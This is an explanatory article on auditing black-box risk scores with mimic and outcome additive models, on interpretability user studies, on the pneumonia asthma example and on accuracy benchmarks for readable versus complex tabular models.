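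The two models agreed on the effect of prior offences over most of the range, and on the effect of age between 20 and 70. They disagreed in three other places:

- At ages 18 and 19, the mimic model gave a low risk, while the outcome model's risk was at its highest.
- The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
- The mimic model also gave women a higher risk, and men a lower one, than the outcomes supported.

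The published paper also reports a disagreement above age 70, for which the earlier version had found too little evidence. Only 0.5% of the defendants, about 30 people, were that old, so the change is not surprising. The earlier version also said that COMPAS rated Native Americans as high-risk although their outcomes suggested a relatively low risk, but Chang and colleagues counted only 11 Native American defendants in these data.

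The Lending Club data cover about 42,500 loans that the online lender made between 2007 and 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans. This interaction was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its scoring model cautiously, so it lagged behind changes in the economy.

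The earlier version reports more differences. The curves for income and loan purpose were flat in the mimic model, but both features helped predict default. Loans to small businesses were the riskiest, and loans for weddings were the safest. Lending Club may have ignored income because borrowers reported it themselves and could easily lie. For credit scores, the outcome model showed very low risk near 800, while the mimic model showed little difference between 750 and 800.

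The mimic model's risk also rose twice as steeply with the interest rate as the outcome model's. But a lender normally sets the rate after judging the risk, so the rate may be a result of the score rather than an input to it. This would help explain why the mimic model in the earlier version matched the scores so closely. Its error was 0.25 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, which means it explained about 97% of the variance.

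### A test for missing features

Suppose a score uses employment history, which also helps predict reoffending, but the audit data omit it. Both models will then tend to make large errors for people with unusual employment histories. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the sizes of the two models' errors are positively correlated across cases.

The table shows the 95% interval for this correlation and the root mean squared error of four kinds of mimic model on each score's own scale.

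| | Scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS had a clearly positive correlation. The mimic models' errors also suggest that something is missing. COMPAS scores had a standard deviation of 2.8, so an error of 2.01 means that the additive model explained only about half of their variance. A random forest did no better, so missing interactions among the recorded features are an unlikely cause.

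A shortage of cases does not explain the error either. Tan and colleagues added another 3,000 people, who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, to the mimic model's training data, and its error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98. When the model was trained on just 1,000 people, its error was only 2.1.

The test cannot detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, because omitting it does not make the outcome model less accurate. A positive correlation can also arise without a missing feature. Outcomes are hardest to predict for people at medium risk, and the mimic model may also make its largest errors in the middle of the 1-to-10 scale. This could partly explain a correlation of about 0.1. For COMPAS, however, the test's conclusion agrees with what others have found about the score's inputs.

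### What can cause a gap between the curves

The simplest explanation for a gap is that the score gives a feature the wrong weight, but an interaction can also produce one. In the four-cell example, suppose the scores are 0, 4, 2 and 10 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the true risks on the same scale are 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the cells are equally common. The mimic model's curves rise by 6 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, and the outcome model's curves rise by 4 and 2. The score is correct in three cells and too high by 4 in the last, but an auditor comparing the curves would conclude that it gives too much weight to both features. Adding a pair term to both models would reveal that the gaps come from an interaction.

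Tan and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the result for young defendants. When they added pairs of features, they found that very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge, and length of stay. If COMPAS cannot represent such interactions, it may have to assign lower risk to all very young people.

Missing features can make a gap appear on the wrong feature. Suppose a score adds 4 points for a hidden feature and ignores a recorded one, and the hidden feature is present in 80% of cases when the recorded one is on and 30% when it is off. The mimic model's curve for the recorded feature will rise by 4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2, although the score does not use that feature. If the hidden feature also adds 4 to the risk, the outcome model's curve will rise by 2 as well, and there will be no gap. If it adds only 1, the outcome model's curve will rise by 0.5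 and the gap will be 1.5. In that case, people with the recorded feature get scores that are too high on average because the score gives the hidden feature too much weight.

Training both models on the same features gives some protection against missing features, because both models use the same substitutes for them. A gap between the models can still be good evidence that a group's scores don't match its outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the hidden model computes those scores.

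The recorded outcomes can also be biased. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch two-thirds of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will then show rates of 20% and 15%. A score that reproduced this difference would match the outcome model, so the audit would not reveal the bias. Tan and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, where historical discrimination may have affected the outcomes of African Americans. If so, the gap for race that they found would understate the true one.

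### The dispute over COMPAS

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) criticises several attempts to explain COMPAS, including Tan and colleagues'. Rudin, Wang and Coker think an additive model is probably the right form, but they call this kind of analysis "not valid because there are many unmeasured features." If age correlates with missing survey answers, for example, the mimic model's age curve will partly reflect those answers.

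The missing features are important. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, although equivant, which owns the score, points out in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them are not predictors in the risk score. According to Rudin and colleagues, the general score depends on two age variables and three subscales with 26 items in total. Of those items, they could calculate only the four about criminal involvement and had none of the 12 on work and education or the ten on substance abuse.

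Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age without these items. They assumed that COMPAS is additive and that age at first arrest adds least to the score when it equals current age. They also assumed that all the other parts can only add to the score. If at most ages someone has the lowest possible value on everything else, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone. They fitted a curve to these lowest scores using 100 people with no known criminal history. On COMPAS's raw scale, the curve falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year up to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

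In this reconstruction, the effect of age is highest for the youngest defendants, whereas Tan and colleagues' mimic model predicted low risk at ages 18 and 19. Both results could be correct if very young defendants tend to have low values on the missing items. The mimic model would then correctly describe the scores that young people receive, but not the age term in the formula.

Rudin and colleagues' method also depends on assumptions that nobody outside the company can fully check. The company's documentation gives a formula that is linear in age, which contradicts their curve. But in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report that the company called this formula informal, and they take this as a sign that the score does transform age. An auditor can also choose the right feature but measure it differently from the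 company. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, but the company said that the score counts arrests. After they switched to arrests, the lower edge for criminal history became somewhat clearer.

The two groups also seem to disagree about race. After subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues predicted the rest of the general score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of boosted trees only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

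A small reduction in error can still conceal a noticeable gap. If the whole reduction came from a constant difference between two groups of equal size, the difference would be

2 √(0.521² − 0.506²) ≈ 0.25

raw points. In their reconstruction, this equals the effect of being more than four years younger, for someone under 33. Their result is therefore compatible with a difference in scores between racial groups that matters to defendants.

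The earlier version of Distill-and-Compare notes that COMPAS does not use race as an input. The mimic model's curve for race must therefore reflect other inputs that correlate with race, possibly including the missing items on work and education. The audit supports the claim that, compared with others who had the same recorded features, African American defendants received higher scores than their recorded outcomes justified, but it cannot show which part of COMPAS caused this.

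### Models built to look harmless

The owner of a biased model might also try to deceive auditors. Many explanation methods change a case's features and observe how the output changes. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered copies of a case, and SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some of the features. The altered cases often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can detect them and return harmless outputs for them, while still making biased decisions about real people.

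Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on data about reoffending, crime and credit. Their models classified real cases purely by race or sex, but the explanations listed irrelevant features as the reason.

This trick does not work against a mimic model trained only on real cases and their actual scores. To harm real people, the hidden model must give them biased scores, and the mimic model learns from those scores. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. Its method fits additive functions to a system's recorded outputs, hiding random features during training so that the functions can give a rough estimate from any subset of features. In ten experiments with deceptive models of this kind, the method ranked the feature the model really used as the most important in at least 89% of cases. LIME and SHAP did so in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception.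 The paper did not test Distill-and-Compare, but both methods fit additive functions to real cases without making any queries.

However, student models that learn from generated cases, such as TREPAN's trees, are vulnerable. A mimic model can also miss a bias that affects only a rare combination of features, or one that works through features missing from the data.

The owner may also decide which records the auditor receives. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage. They found that removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors, even in simple comparisons between groups. Distill-and-Compare estimates whole curves from such records, so it is likely to be at least as sensitive to these changes.

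### Later audits

Rawal and colleagues also applied their method to Amazon's product rankings, using data that the news organisation The Markup had collected. Auditors commonly train a complex model to mimic such a system, then explain that model with SHAP. Two random forests that were both 69% accurate gave different explanations. In The Markup's forest, the most important features were whether Amazon owned the brand and the product's reviews, but the order of importance changed in a forest with default settings. Rawal and colleagues' method also ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand as the most important feature, and it identified whether Amazon was the seller as another important one.

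The method is presented as an alternative to mimic models, but its additive functions themselves approximate the rankings. Like Distill-and-Compare, it avoids the second approximation that SHAP adds, but the choice of model can still affect the result because equally accurate additive models can have different curves. The method also has no outcome model, so it can show which features predict a ranking but not whether the ranking is justified.

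Auditors who can query a model can approximate it much more closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical prediction models, most of which contained planted flaws, and wrote a surrogate for each. The surrogates explained an average of 97.6% of the variance in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's surrogates. The lowest average for any model was 92.3%, for a neural network. An auditor who queries a model has to supply all of its inputs, so the missing features that limited the COMPAS audit are not a problem.

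However, a model built to deceive auditors could detect artificial queries and score them differently from real cases. An auditor who can query the model and also has real records could train one mimic model on each set of cases and compare their curves. If the curve for race were steep on the real cases and flat on the artificial ones, that would be a warning sign but not proof of deception, because a different mix of points can change the curves even when the model scores both kinds of case the same way.

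## What people can read, and what readability costs in accuracy

The case for additive models assumes that people can read their graphs correctly. Tan and colleagues tested this with 50 people, all doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. The researchers distilled their larger network for hourly bike rentals into six explanations: two sets of curves, two decision trees, a linear model and a list of rules. Each person saw one explanation and answered six questions. They had to name the most important feature, rank all the features, describe how demand depends on the hour, list the features that raise demand, work out how the prediction for 11 o'clock changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20, and look for an error in the data.

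Errors in the table are root mean squared, in hundreds of bikes. The next four columns give the share of people who succeeded at a task.

| | People | Error | Ranked top two features | Described daily peaks | Calculated temperature change | Found data error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five curves | 12 | 1.07 | 75% | 75% | 33% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Tree of depth four | 12 | 1.16 | 58% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 17.5 |
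| Two curves | 7 | 1.14 | 100% | 57% | 14% | – | 7.2 |
| Tree of depth two | 7 | 1.30 | 86% | 0% | 100% | – | 6.2 |
| Linear, two features | 6 | 1.54 | 83% | 0% | 83% | – | 5.2 |
| Five rules | 6 | 1.47 | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 14.9 |

The two largest explanations differed most clearly in what people learned about how demand varies by hour. Nine of the 12 people with curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, and five of them mentioned commuting or rush hour. Nobody with the tree noticed both peaks; most described a single rise and fall over the day, and the rest thought that demand only increases. If the two explanations were equally good, a split of nine to none would occur less than once in a thousand studies.

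The other differences are less certain. Four people with the curves and one with the tree found the data error (demand looked low in spring and high in winter). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. People with the tree took almost six minutes longer on average, but their times varied so widely that this difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

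The curves probably helped because one graph shows the whole effect of the hour. In a tree, tests on the hour appear on several branches, below tests on other features, so the reader has to combine the paths. A tree with only 16 leaves for five features may also be too small to represent both peaks well. Ranking the features from the tree was difficult for a similar reason. Of those who saw the five curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly, but none of those who saw the tree did. Their most common mistake was to swap season and working day, perhaps because working day first appears higher in the tree.

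For bike rentals, the five curves in the study were easier to use and more accurate than any tree that fitted on a page, although Tan and colleagues describe trees as generally more accurate than additive explanations. The researchers stopped at depth four because a deeper tree would not fit legibly on a sheet of paper. A tree of depth six, with 64 leaves, was very hard to read and still had an error of 1.00, against 0.98 for an additive student with all 12 features. The distilled tree that reached 0.60 must have been far larger. Trees were also less accurate than additive students on three of the other four data sets. For pneumonia, for example, the tree had an AUC of 79.4%, against 82.2% for the additive student.

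The results were less favourable on the temperature question, a test close to Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility. Only a third of the people with five curves answered correctly, and only one in seven of those with two curves did. Everyone with the small tree got it right, as did five of the six people with the linear model, because both display exact numbers. With curves, people have to read two heights off a graph and subtract them, which is harder than it sounds, so software that displays the exact contribution at each value would probably help.

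The linear model was the quickest to read, but everyone who used it said that demand rises with the hour, which is wrong for much of the day. A model that is easy to read can therefore still mislead its readers.

The questions also suited additive models, because none were about how the effect of one feature depends on another. Someone who read the hour curve perfectly could still wrongly expect a rush hour on Sunday, because the curve averages working days and weekends. None of the 50 people saw a heat map, so the study did not test whether people can read pair terms.

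### How many graphs are too many

Going from two features to five raised readers' average time from 7.2 to 11.7 minutes for curves, and from 6.2 to 17.5 minutes for trees. For curves, that is 1.5 extra minutes per added graph. At that rate, 50 graphs would take more than an hour, although practice or fatigue might change the rate. The groups with two features also took part in a later stage of the study, so the comparison between two and five features is rougher than the one between five curves and a tree.

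Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, offer rules of thumb for presenting larger models. If a model has fewer than about 50 terms, they advise showing the graphs in an order familiar to experts, such as patient history first and laboratory results later. If it has fewer than 100, they would still show every term, perhaps sorted by importance. Beyond that, experts cannot examine all the terms carefully, and sorting becomes essential. They suggest combining several measures of a term's importance, such as the loss of AUC when it is removed and its largest contribution for any patient. They based these limits on their own judgment rather than on tests with readers.

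They also built a model far beyond these limits, with 4,456 terms for 3,956 features, to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could read the whole model, so they explained individual predictions by listing the terms that raised a patient's risk the most. For one patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of inpatient visits: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, ten in the last six months and four in the last three months. Large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug came next.

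This list is easy to understand, but its six terms add only 1.49 to the patient's log-odds, which is 30% of the roughly 4.95 needed to move from the average risk of 8.9% to 93%. Thousands of smaller terms supply the rest. Four of the six terms also count overlapping sets of visits. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is far fewer than 4,456 but still a lot for a doctor to check. A sorted list also cannot replace a review of the whole model, because a dangerous term may never rank near the top for the patients someone examines.

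### The asthma term

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how readers can benefit from seeing every term in a model. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale.

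One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could send asthmatics home without the care that had protected them.

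The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not know what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma effect, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

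Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem with a GA2M, which they trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. The model had a curve for each of 46 features, plus ten pair terms. Its graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. These patients may also have received earlier or more aggressive care.

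Other graphs showed how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape between 40 and 120, a range in which no patient had a recorded value. For 91% of patients, hospitals had recorded a zero, apparently because staff had considered the heart rate normal or had not measured it. One heat map showed that cancer raised the risk most among the youngest adults, whereas the risk for patients without cancer rose with age.

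An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Deleting the term sets its contribution to zero for everyone, which leaves the average risk score unchanged because the software centres each term. If the expert instead redraws the graph so that asthma raises the risk, they must choose by how much. They cannot estimate this from the data because few of the asthmatics went without intensive treatment.

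Removing the feature before training would be less safe, because related features such as chronic lung disease could absorb its effect, and no graph would reveal the problem. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, therefore advises analysts to keep suspect features in the model until they have found and removed the bias. Whether a term needs editing depends on the decision the model will support. Caruana notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care.

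Readability cost no accuracy in these two problems. The table gives each model's AUC on test data.

| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, an early boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia test set contains about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01. The errors partly cancel when models are compared on the same patients, but the exact ranking is still uncertain. The table also leaves out the networks from the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues say had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the GA2M. Logistic regression did worse partly because it used age and other measurements grouped into ranges that experts had chosen. Giving the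 GA2M the same ranges lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

Editing the asthma term would probably lower the model's measured accuracy further, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A model can therefore score higher on the test by keeping a pattern that makes it dangerous to use.

### Repairing a student and its teacher

An additive student distilled from one of the old networks would probably have shown the asthma effect too, as a lower value for patients with asthma. Caruana argues that if the rule-based method found the pattern, the network probably did too.

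However, a student without a pair term for age and asthma might not show the fault. If the network lowered the log-odds by 0.5 for younger asthmatics and raised them by 0.5 for an equal number of older ones, the two effects would cancel and the student's asthma curve would be flat.

Editing the student to fix a fault doesn't change the network's outputs. The hospital could replace the network with the edited student, but then the network has only supplied training targets. Or it could keep the network and add a correction to its output, which works only if the effect is the same for everyone. If the network lowers the log-odds by 0.8 for younger asthmatics and 0.2 for older ones, the student's curve shows an average of −0.5. Adding 0.5 to the network's output for every asthmatic then leaves the log-odds 0.3 below what they would be with no asthma effect for younger patients, and 0.3 above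 for older ones.

Retraining the network on altered data could remove the fault, and researchers could check the result by training a new student model. But the researchers in the 1990s worried about faults that nobody had thought to look for, and some of these could be in behaviour that the student fails to match.

### What additive models cost on current benchmarks

In InterpretML, the developers of the EBM software describe EBMs as "often as accurate as state-of-the-art blackbox models". The largest current test of this claim is TabArena, a public benchmark whose organisers keep adding new methods. Of its 51 data sets, *Position* (2026) counts 30 with yes/no outcomes, eight with several classes and 13 with numerical outcomes. TabArena uses AUC for the yes/no data sets, log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct class) for those with several classes, and root mean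 squared error for the numerical ones.

TabArena summarises the results with Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should do better on about ten data sets for every one on which it does worse. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 99 entries as of late October 2026, and the table lists some of them. "Tuned" means that the organisers searched for good settings, and "ensembled" that they combined models with several settings. For the highest-rated version of each method, the last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each data set was, on average.

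| | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 861 | 949 | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,138 | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,336 | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | – | – | 7.6% |
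| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | – | – | 4.4% |

CatBoost builds boosted trees, as XGBoost and LightGBM do. The last two rows are tabular foundation models. An EBM with default settings now does at least as well as a tuned random forest, the kind of model that Lou and colleagues used as their target in 2012 and 2013. It also matches XGBoost and LightGBM with default settings. But tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM and only 62 to the EBM, probably because a model restricted to single-feature curves and pairwise interactions has less to gain from them. The fully tuned LightGBM should beat the fully tuned EBM on about 71% of data sets.

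The EBM's error is modestly higher than LightGBM's. A rough conversion of the last column suggests a difference of about 4%, and the first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025), puts it at about 7%. For a yes/no outcome, the error is one minus the AUC, so if an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM's would be about 0.904 to 0.907. The gap to the best models is larger. A 20.6% lower error would raise an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92.

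The EBM falls further behind when the outcome is numerical. On the 13 regression data sets, LightGBM had a rating of 1,515 and every version of the EBM was below 1,200, so LightGBM should beat them at least 85% of the time. A numerical outcome usually contains more information per case than a yes or no, so an unrestricted model may learn more complex interactions from the same number of cases. But 13 data sets is a small sample, and the ratings have wide margins of error.

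In little more than a year, foundation models have widened the accuracy gap between readable models and the best methods. The best method was 277 rating points ahead of the best EBM in June 2025 and 703 points ahead in October 2026. Those gaps correspond to beating the EBM on 83% and 98% of data sets. The leading scores are still rising. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the top model in November had a rating of 1,998.

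Readable models may also lose more accuracy than these figures show, because EBMs with the default number of pairs can have too many heat maps to read. The highest EBM rating is for an ensemble of several EBMs. In regression, an average of additive models is still additive, though it may have more pairs to read. In classification, an ensemble that averages probabilities is no longer additive on the log-odds scale, so the single tuned EBM's rating of 1,220 is a better guide to the accuracy of a readable model.

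### When the gap is small

On some data sets, a readable model loses no accuracy, which averages can hide. On the 2025 leaderboard, versions of the EBM came first on two of the 51 data sets. Jia and colleagues compared six models on small regression data sets with at most nine features. An EBM with four interactions had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN at 1.63, although ranks do not show how large the differences were. This EBM had at most 13 graphs, so a person could read all of it. With so little data, a restricted model avoids much of the overfitting that affects boosted trees.

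Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. They tuned all the models extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is consistent with the results in TabArena, where the readable model is worse on most data sets but not all, and often by a small amount. Their comparison predates the foundation models that now lead.

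*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed published studies that tried both kinds of model on real tabular data. It found no statistically significant average difference on any of three performance measures. Most of the networks were of a simple, older type, and the studies prepared and tuned their models in different ways, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The review is good evidence that GAMs have performed about as well as the networks applied researchers normally use, but it doesn't establish that they match the best networks available.

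The EBM's results are a fair guide to what readable models can achieve on numerical outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on the regression problems. Methods designed to produce especially simple models took significantly longer to train.

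### Explaining a black box or replacing it

An analyst who wants readable graphs can distil an ensemble or train an additive model directly on the true outcomes. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued for replacing black boxes with models readable from the start, because explanations fitted afterwards can be unreliable or misleading. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes this a principle for high-stakes decisions, recommending interpretable models "if possible, rather than 'explained' black box models."

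The argument is that a student gives little reason to keep its black-box teacher, however closely the two match. If the match is almost perfect, the organisation could use the student instead, and if it is poor, the student's graphs describe the teacher badly. The pneumonia study supports this view, since the readable model was among the most accurate and experts could correct it.

The empirical claim is that a readable model can replace a black box with little loss of accuracy. Rudin wrote that no algorithm is consistently best on tabular data and that the differences are often small compared with the effects of tuning. TabArena partly supports this. Tuning and ensembling add more to LightGBM's rating than the 156 points that separate it from the EBM. But the best foundation model is 546 points ahead of LightGBM, more than twice what LightGBM gains from tuning. The claim still holds reasonably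 well for boosted trees, but not for newer models.

However, higher benchmark accuracy does not always lead to better decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that complicated black boxes, combined with messy data, lead to worse decisions in practice. The asthma term is an example, because a test on the hospital's own records would not count it as a mistake. A benchmark cannot measure the value of finding such faults, so a difference of a few hundredths in AUC does not show which model is safer to use.

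Defenders of distillation have three main replies. One is that people often need to understand the model already making decisions. A defendant with a COMPAS score gains little from learning how a better model would have worked. An additive model trained on the outcomes cannot show how the deployed model works. In Tan and colleagues' test with an interaction-free formula, such a model described the formula almost perfectly, so its curves would not have shown the network's mistakes. This reply is strong for audits, but it does not justify choosing a black box for a new system.

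A teacher can also label cases whose outcomes nobody has recorded. This helps when labels are scarce, but extra cases can only bring the student closer to the teacher. So the student will be much more accurate than an additive model trained on the labels only if the teacher is clearly more accurate to begin with, in ways that single-feature curves and pairwise interactions can represent. In the COMPAS audit, adding 3,000 people without recorded outcomes hardly improved the mimic model. An additive model has few shapes to learn, so it may need fewer extra cases than a neural network or a tree.

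The third reply is that a teacher's outputs are less noisy than labels. If patients in one part of a curve have a true risk of 10%, each recorded outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the average of n outcomes has a standard error of 0.3/√n. If the teacher's estimates in that region are all 0.03 too high, a student that copies them will also be wrong by 0.03. With fewer than 100 labelled patients, the average of the labels typically has a larger error than this. Adding patients reduces the error from label noise but not the teacher's systematic error, so with 10,000 patients the labels' standard error is 0.003, a tenth of the teacher's error.

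Distillation should therefore help most where labelled cases are few and the teacher is good. The published evidence is mixed. Distillation improved Craven and Shavlik's trees, but single trees are unusually sensitive to noise. It gave Tan and colleagues' GA2Ms no consistent advantage. Foundation models are promising teachers because they are strong on small data sets, but Tanna and colleagues' neural students did better when trained on the labels alone.

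For a new system, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to GAMs and then to more complex models, and measuring the gain at each step. If an additive model trained on the labels is nearly as accurate as the best black box, there is little reason to use the black box. If the gap is large, the analyst can look for missing interactions, for example with Jia and colleagues' method, before giving up on a readable model. The organisation can then deploy the model its experts have read and edited, and use the black box only to check how much accuracy that model still lacks.
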